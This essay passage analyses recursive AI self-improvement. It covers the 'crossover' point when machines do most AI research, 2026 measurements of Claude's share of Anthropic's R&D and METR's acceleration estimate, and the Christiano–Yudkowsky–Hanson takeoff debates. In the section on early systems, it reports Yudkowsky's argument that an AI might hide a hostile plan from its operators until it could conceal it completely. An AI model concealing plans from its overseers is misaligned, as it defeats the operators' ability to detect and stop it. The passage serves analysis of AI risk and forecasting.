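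The growth rate rises fastest around year 4, gaining 17 percentage points in the year before and 17 in the year after, so crossover is the middle of the change. But the rise is gradual, with no sudden jump. Growth takes four years to go from 20 to 80 per cent, then levels off just below 100 per cent, the rate at which the machines' own contribution grows.

A laboratory can also pass crossover without speeding up. If it dismissed the people who supplied 15 of its 16 units of human effort in year 0, machines would immediately provide half the effort, but the total would fall from 17 units to 2. If it instead doubled its human effort every year, the total would double every year too, but machines would always provide one seventeenth of it.

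In the table, the machines' effort doubles for no stated reason. Adding Bostrom's feedback can make crossover even harder to see. Suppose people supply 16 units of effort a year, machines start with none, and every 4 units from either source add 1 unit to the machines' effort the following year. This is Bostrom's equation with a constant recalcitrance of 4, if a machine's intelligence is measured by the effort it can supply. Total effort is 16 units in year 0, then 20, 25, 31.25 and about 39. The machines' share rises from 49 per cent in year 3 to 59 per cent in year 4, but the total grows by exactly 25 per cent every year. The growth rate would rise only if recalcitrance fell as the machines improved, and supplying more than half the effort doesn't cause it to fall.

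A project's dependence on the outside world can still matter a great deal. Grace compares two imaginary projects that start at a tenth of the world's size, growing at the same pace. One produces all its own inputs, so it is past crossover from the start, while the other initially gets most of its inputs from the world. The self-sufficient project reaches its "singularity" much sooner and more abruptly because all its inputs double when it doubles in size. When the other project doubles, its inputs grow much less because the world has not doubled. This difference is present throughout the projects' growth and does not come from a jump when the second project begins to produce more than half of its own inputs.

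The examples with 16 human units assume that human and machine effort add, with a unit from a machine worth the same as a unit from a person. This assumption would be wrong if only people could do some of the tasks. The definition of crossover also depends on it, because people and machines have definite shares of the work only if their contributions add.

### Who writes the code and who leads the work

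In 2026 several organisations measured AI's part in AI research. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and above 80 per cent in May 2026.

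The number of lines of code an AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. If an engineer writes the same 100 lines as before and Claude adds 900 lines of tools, Claude has written 90 per cent of the code without replacing any of the engineer's work.

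Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how far AI is building its own next version. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the results on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely by itself.

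In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Whether Claude does most of the work therefore depends on whether collaboration counts as doing the work. One weakness of the method is that Claude served as both investigator and grader, and the two models may make the same errors in judging how much Claude contributes.

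Two figures are also too few to predict when Claude will lead half of the work. A straight line through them reaches half in about February 2027. If the share had kept growing exponentially at the same rate, it would have passed half by early October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

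About 88 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to a company figure that Decrypt reported in October 2026. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of over 90 per cent, which measures how much code AI wrote rather than how often people were involved. A change that an engineer describes and the AI writes in full would count towards both figures. AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code.

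### How much faster the research goes

Another approach is to estimate how much AI has sped up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

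METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less precise in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

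*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Reasonable alternative analyses of the scores put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule out this reading.

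Comparing rates of progress also assumes that points on the index are equal steps, which Lewis doubts. Outsiders cannot check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to rely on its judgement for the 80 per cent.

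Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. Of every 1.7 units of progress, 0.7 would not have happened without AI, so AI accounts for about 41 per cent. On this measure, crossover comes when AI doubles the pace. At the ends of METR's range, total speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, AI's share would be about 19 and 62 per cent if AI still caused four fifths of the increase. The range therefore leaves open whether Anthropic has passed crossover. These shares may also be too low, because coding agents were already in use during part of METR's earlier comparison period.

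Anthropic has had difficulty deciding whether the speed-up has reached 2. In August it said publicly that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. These estimates are all too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to have any practical meaning.

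### The labour behind a doubling

The speed-up in researchers' work has to be larger than the speed-up in overall progress, because their work is only one input. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute.

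Suppose software and compute each contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If the growth of compute doesn't change, software has to contribute 3 units to double the total, three times as much as before. If software had contributed two thirds of the progress at the start, it would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a wider range, from 2 to 3, because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

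Better software depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple formula in which the two are equally important, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling the rate of progress therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes still more labour. Allowing for this, she estimates that the labour needed is about ten times what people would supply without AI, though she calls the estimate very uncertain.

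Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but staff reports are weak evidence. In a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic itself expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

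If Cotra is right, nine tenths of the labour behind Anthropic's research would be missing without AI. But a speed-up of 1.7, estimated for the same month, implies that the company would lose only about two fifths of its research progress.

### One company, several crossover dates

The date on which Anthropic passed crossover depends on what counts as the machine's share:

| What counts as the machine's share | Latest estimate | When it passes half |
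|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude writes | Over 90% | Between February 2025 and May 2026 |
| Work in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% | By August 2026 |
| Research labour that would be missing without AI | About 90% | By March 2026, if the poll's median was no more than twice too high |
| Progress that would be missing without AI | About 41% | Probably not yet, but METR's range allows it |
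| Work that Claude leads | 26% in August | Late 2026 to mid-2027, by extrapolation |
| Work that Claude does alone | None in August | Unknown |

Better data would narrow some of these dates but would not make them agree, because they concern different things. The share of labour also has a deeper problem. Suppose AI makes a researcher ten times as productive. Removing the AI would eliminate nine tenths of the output, but removing the researcher might eliminate all of it, since Claude did none of the measured work alone. By that reasoning, the AI deserves 90 per cent of the credit and the researcher 100 per cent. If 16 units of human effort are simply added to 16 units of machine effort, each side clearly supplies half, but if each side multiplies what the other can do, there may be no answer to which of them "mainly" drives the improvement.

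Lifland and colleagues use a threshold that doesn't require dividing credit between people and machines. Their "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives at roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Because the threshold compares two complete teams, it makes sense even when people and machines multiply each other's work. It is still hard to date. Extending the trend in the automation of Anthropic's work gives late 2027, and extending the staff's own estimates gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match a speed-up of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

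### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Bostrom's definition also requires a boundary between the system and the "others" who work on it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Moving the boundary between system and others can change the date of crossover even if nothing changes in the laboratory.

If the self is a single trained model, self-improvement has barely begun. When one version of Claude helps build the next, the old version doesn't improve and the new one has done none of the work. If the self is the whole line of Claude models, the shares in the table apply. If it is Anthropic, including its staff, the company may have been past crossover since it was founded, because its own people and products have done most of the work on its models. If it is the whole world economy, all improvement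 is self-improvement, because no one outside it could do the work. Kremer's model of population has this last kind of feedback.

A good reason to draw the boundary around the line of models is that a company can copy machine labour and run it faster as soon as it has the computing power, which it can't do with its staff. A loop that runs mostly through machines may therefore behave differently from one that runs through people, even if the same company owns both.

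Salvaggio is more concerned with where the loop's standard for improvement comes from. He quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". He accepts that training on answers a computer can check has made models much better at coding, but doubts that it gives them the other abilities they would need to drive their own improvement, such as choosing a worthwhile question. He also worries that many copies of one model, left to themselves, will converge on the same ideas.

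His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest of the research. They made poor use of feedback and stuck with approaches that had clearly failed.

Anthropic had more encouraging results in April 2026, when it let agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people supplied much of the judgement by choosing the problem and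 deciding how to score it. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Another of the company's tests bears more directly on judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and asked different models what they would have done. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent. The rise in five months is some evidence that models' judgement is improving, but the figures don't show that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

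Salvaggio's objection is strong against a loop that runs without people, but weaker against the kind Anthropic describes, in which people keep choosing the problems and machines do a growing share of everything else.

### Why a blurred crossover might still matter

People who expect an explosion can accept that crossover has no exact date. In the example with 16 human units, total effort grows by 6 per cent in year 0, a rate that would double it in twelve years. By year 8, the machines supply 256 units and the total nearly doubles each year. The laboratory has changed, even though nobody could name the day it happened. In its May review, METR likewise faulted Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

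Cotra argues that the feedback could be very strong. Better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because each person would direct far more work than before.

However, handing work over to machines can speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. By Cotra's own reasoning, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so a laboratory that went from one unit of labour to ten and stayed there would gradually slow down again. Without more computing power, it would need AI to multiply its researchers' work by more and more just to hold its new pace. The feedback can produce an explosion only if each generation of models adds more to the laboratory's research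 than the growing difficulty of new ideas takes away.

Whether a laboratory has passed crossover is a poor guide to how much its progress has sped up. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both had AI writing most of their code by October 2026. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up and a steady rise in its internal capability index. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

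## Gradual or abrupt takeoff

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but the estimate doesn't cover what any further acceleration would look like. Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it will be "fast" or "slow". These words sometimes describe how long the transition takes and sometimes whether it includes a jump.

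A takeoff can be very fast without being discontinuous, and it can have a large discontinuity but otherwise be slow. If one machine's ability doubles every month for a year, it ends the year 4,096 times as capable without ever departing from that trend. Suppose another machine's ability doubles every ten years, except that one afternoon a discovery brings fifty years' worth of progress, multiplying its ability by 32.

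Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "slow" for a smooth takeoff that might be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Two people can therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether to call the takeoff slow.

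### Christiano's argument

The best-known case for a smooth takeoff is the one that Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, built from a few simple premises:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the full version.
2. Many people will be trying to build very powerful AI, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first.
3. A slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much as the full version.

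It follows that the world will already be changing very quickly when the most powerful AI arrives. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Before anybody has an AI that improves AI a lot, people will already be using one that improves it a little.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on how crowded the field is, since a lone inventor can skip the intermediate versions if nobody else is looking for them. The argument depends most on the third, because some technologies do almost nothing until they are complete. Christiano thought the basic argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

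### The test of economic doublings

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. World output has recently grown by about 3 or 4 per cent a year.

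The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would pass, because a growing economy that has doubled in the past year has also at least doubled in the past four.

The historical record supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found none since about 3000 BC, and the figures for earlier dates are largely guesswork. By this test the Industrial Revolution was gradual, though it changed nearly everything about how people lived.

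A takeoff near the borderline of this test would not feel gradual. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI adds only about 1 per cent to human output. Growth in the years between is 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent, and the first two figures would not lead anyone to expect the 100 per cent year that follows.

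This economy narrowly fails the test because its four-year doubling ends about eight days after its one-year doubling begins. If AI output grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of tripling, the four-year doubling would end eight months before the one-year doubling began, and the economy would pass. Neither growth curve contains a jump, so the test partly measures speed, and a smooth takeoff can fail it by being too fast.

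### The pace at which machines take over

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the essay at length in writing. Christiano's central claim was that when machines take over the work of improving AI, they will at first improve it about as fast as people already were. If machines were much faster, he said, they would have taken over earlier.

Suppose that people double the quality of AI systems every year. A machine that would need ten years to do this alone is a minor help. A later machine needs two years, and one after that needs one year, which matches the people. Machines could first take over this work at a doubling time of one week only if no earlier machine could do it in a month or a year. Christiano saw no reason for such a gap. He argued that if some system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month,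 and the explosion would have happened then.

He still thought progress could become very fast. Once AI made the whole field twice as fast, he thought the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If those times kept halving, they would add up to a year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started.

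Yudkowsky answered with the evolution of humans from apes, asking exactly when our ancestors' intelligence had been just as fast as natural selection. Christiano replied that culture overtook biological evolution roughly when the two were equally fast. He also thought the comparison was weak, because evolution never selected for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies try to make every version as useful as they can.

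This reply is stronger for abilities that developers know they want and can measure than for an ability that nobody is looking for. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution selected for, the human case shows that some small changes to a mind's design bring very large and general gains. Richard Ngo examined Christiano's side of this dispute in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He added that settling the dispute would change little for AI safety, because Christiano's continuous takeoff was already much faster than any mainstream view predicted.

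### Early systems that change little

Yudkowsky also disputed the premise that a slightly worse AI has almost as much effect as a better one. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that most of the economy cannot make use of small gains in intelligence. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting approval to sell it takes far longer. A car that drives itself correctly in 99 per cent of situations is worth almost nothing on ordinary roads. An AI might therefore have little economic effect until it was powerful enough to bypass these obstacles.

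He also pointed out that a small gain in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of a hostile plan from its operators would have good reason to wait, but a slightly more capable one that could hide all of it would have good reason to act. Although ability would have risen smoothly, the operators would see no sign of the plan until it was too late to stop it.

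Christiano answered that much of the economy is open to improvement, including factories, robots, solar panels and data centres, and that some countries would allow what others forbade. He also asked for precedents, arguing that if a strange prototype can go from useless to decisive, other inventions should sometimes go from no value to enormous value in one step. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor. Christiano objected that the aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much, and that by then aviation was an ordinary industry.

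They had figures for one case, the game of Go. On DeepMind's figures, its program AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year. At that earlier rate, the improvement would have taken sixteen years instead of about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for flaws in the ratings, Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind had arrived ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to a large company's investment in a field of small teams. He expected no such jump in the most important AI research, because companies would already be spending vast sums on it.

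On this view, jumps do happen where little money is invested, so the disagreement is about whether the decisive idea will come from where companies are already looking. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from the edges of a large field. For example, the billions spent on improving software in general had not produced a rival to AlphaGo.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected similar events right up to the end. They did record forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16. Models from two companies reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result is mild evidence for Yudkowsky, who had given it about twice the probability. But it is evidence about the speed of progress, and smooth progress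 that was faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same result.

### Hanson's objection to a local explosion

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Robin Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but notes that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they both wrote for. He argued against a *local* explosion, in which a single project grows within days or weeks from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined.

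Hanson regards intelligence as a large collection of tools, skills and pieces of knowledge. A mind gets better mainly by adding to this collection and improving each part, so no single insight makes it better at everything. He sees innovation in the wider world the same way, as mostly small improvements scattered over millions of people and firms who buy, copy and build on one another's work. To overtake everyone, a project would have to out-innovate all of them together while using little of their work and letting little of its own leak out.

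A project with a millionth of the world's capacity has to double its own capacity about twenty times to match the world's, even if the world's capacity stops growing. Each doubling must come from the project's own discoveries, which rivals have strong reasons to copy.

Yudkowsky again appealed to evolution, replying that human ancestors gained their whole advantage within one line of descent, without trading improvements with other apes. He also doubted that AI projects could exchange parts as easily as companies exchange goods, because a component designed for one mind may not work in another. A project whose AI could redesign its own basic architecture might therefore get far ahead of the others without trading with them. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as support. Starting with only the rules of Go, it played against itself for three days and surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten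 Lee Sedol. A single company had built it, using a fairly simple design. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a system able to do most of what people do would need a great many such abilities.

Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. A single network now writes code, translates and proves theorems, so general ability needs far fewer separately built modules than Hanson's view implies. But these models got much of their knowledge from text that billions of people wrote, and they run on chips from a worldwide industry, which is closer to Hanson's account of where ability comes from. No project has pulled far ahead of the others either. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same month.

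Hanson still thinks growth could become much faster. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted the history of world output with periods of hunting, farming and industry, each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. He took this as weak evidence that within a century a new period might begin in which the economy doubles in days. Such a change would be more dramatic than anything in Christiano's essay, and it might well fail Christiano's test, since the economy could pass from slow doublings to fast ones in less than four years. Hanson expects the growth to be spread across the world economy, not controlled by a single project. Someone can therefore share his doubts about local explosions and still expect an abrupt takeoff.

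### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides appealed to history, which AI Impacts has examined most systematically. Its *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020) covers 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measures each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. If bridges had been getting ten metres longer every year and a new one was 500 metres longer than the record, that would be a jump of about fifty years. The study counts jumps of ten years or more and calls those of at least a hundred years large.

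Ten events produced large jumps that the researchers considered well supported by the data. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump, equal to several thousand years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram.

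About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps and chose many trends that people had suggested as likely examples. Even in this selected group, large jumps occurred about once per trend per thousand years, or a 1 per cent chance per trend in any decade. But some of the trends go back to ancient times, when little happened for centuries, so the rate may be higher in a field as busy as AI.

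A jump in a measurement may also matter less than it appears to. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially. The atomic bomb mattered a great deal, but the size of its jump depends on the measure. In 2021 Yudkowsky remarked that some graph could surely make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially one that showed destruction per dollar of the whole industry's spending instead of per bomb. Christiano answered that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he thought that with a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the improvement in destruction per dollar would have been significant but not extraordinary.

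The survey gives reason not to expect large jumps by default, but it does not rule them out. Its data are less useful for judging self-improvement, because none of the ten inventions invented its successor.

### Davidson's compute model

Tom Davidson estimated the length of a smooth takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that can readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, and he thought clearly superhuman systems would probably follow within another year.

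The model is based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A laboratory can raise it by spending more, buying better chips or finding better methods. Davidson's best guess was that AI capable of every cognitive task would need about ten thousand times as much effective compute as AI capable of a fifth of them. The takeoff lasts as long as it takes to close that gap. As AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and software, effective compute grows faster and the gap closes sooner.

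For example, suppose the takeoff requires a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the takeoff would last four years. If the first tenfold increase took a year and automation made each later one take a quarter less time than the one before, the takeoff would last about two years and nine months. With the same acceleration, a hundredfold increase would take a year and nine months.

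Davidson's result doesn't date human parity or crossover, and it doesn't require a special point between them. In the model, machines take over tasks one after another, yet the whole economy may still be transformed in three or four years. But the model can't be evidence that a takeoff will be smooth, because it assumes smoothness. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would say that the missing abilities might arrive together, after a small increase in compute or a single new idea.

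### The record from 2023 to 2026

METR's time horizons are the most useful series for comparing these views with recent events, because they cover several years in the same unit. Writing in August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* at a year in which he had thought very fast progress was possible. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Even so, he found no very large jumps, and progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before.

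The acceleration continued in the next measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Part of the series | Doubling time |
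|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days |

The rows are not strictly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks between estimates. A January 2026 revision with more tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series (METR, 2026). Still, the doubling times fall in moderate steps, as one would expect if progress were speeding up smoothly.

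The biggest recent step in the series was from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, a gain of 1.3 doublings. At the 196-day rate, that is about eight months of progress, but it took only two and a half months, which put Opus 4.6 about half a year ahead of the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking Opus 4.6's score literally, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a score of 66 hours would have been a jump of only about two years of progress, and AI Impacts did not count jumps of less than ten years.

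Cotra's essay also records how surprising the step was. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR obtained it on different tasks. Her January forecast, which extended the trend, was more accurate than her feeling in March, after one impressive model, that the trend had broken.

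### How far to trust the time horizons

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Some of the human completion times behind them are uncertain, and METR had to estimate others without a successful human attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the trend itself wrong. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noisy task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

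Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the scores of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though each is a factor of ten. Within the easier range, a small improvement could make a model's horizon appear to jump. The best models had already passed that range by March 2025, so if anything the earlier doublings were easier, and the range can't explain why the doubling time has shortened since.

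A more serious limit is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can check. METR's update added some that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. The models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful when asked to design new tests of AI, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

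Work inside the companies may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons implied by models' benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their models actually complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Converting benchmark scores into horizons adds some error, but that error seems unlikely to account for a factor of 33. A smooth, steep curve on tests can therefore coexist with a much lower one in practice.

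### What the record can and cannot decide

Anthropic's internal scores are consistent with a small jump. In a pseudonymous post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the scores and found that they fitted well with a jump at the company's Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope. Outsiders cannot distinguish this pattern from a smooth acceleration because most of the underlying evidence is redacted.

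Up to late 2026, progress in AI has looked more like Christiano's description than Yudkowsky's. Weaker systems arrived first, companies used them, and they became more useful from one version to the next. Christiano said in 2021 that before any explosion, AI would make people and machines together twice as good at improving AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that figure, if one company can represent the field.

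Yudkowsky never denied that weaker systems would come first. When Christiano pressed him about them, he asked sarcastically whether a few impressive precursors would make an explosion acceptable. His prediction is about the last stretch, and both views allow for smooth progress before it. The economic record is also closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Machines can do a day's skilled programming, yet world output is growing far more slowly than the 19 per cent a year needed to double in four years. If the economy doubles in one year before it has completed a four-year doubling, Christiano will have been wrong by his own test, even if no measure of AI ability ever jumps.

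In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly distinguished the pace of AI progress from an intelligence explosion. The Anthropic findings convinced him that full automation of AI research was much nearer than he had thought. They made him only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating after that, which he said "could go either way". Even without such acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

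## Does self-improvement accelerate or fade?

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating after machines take over the research depends on how much AI improves with each extra unit of research. The strongest case against an intelligence explosion is that improvements will become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. A sceptic can argue this and still grant that machines will reach the human level, pass crossover and do all the research themselves.

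### The returns condition

Suppose that S = E^r, where S is the quality of AI software and E is the total research effort that has gone into it so far. Quality here means efficiency, so software of quality 2 does the same work as software of quality 1 with half the computing power. The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of total effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the quality. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple for the quality to double.

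Next, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort arrives at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of S then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before it, but twice as many researchers supply that effort. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last doubling, or 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

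| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | When the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 years 4 months | After 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 years 3 months | After 9 years 2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 years 7 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years | Never |

At r = 0.5, quality rises by 1 every year, so software that starts at 1 takes 1,023 years to reach 1,024. Sandberg's exponent φ, which separated exponential from hyperbolic growth, equals 2 − 1/r in this model, so the dividing line is 1 for both measures.

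This is a real threshold, but it describes how quickly a research problem gets harder, not human intelligence. A field can be above or below it regardless of who does the research.

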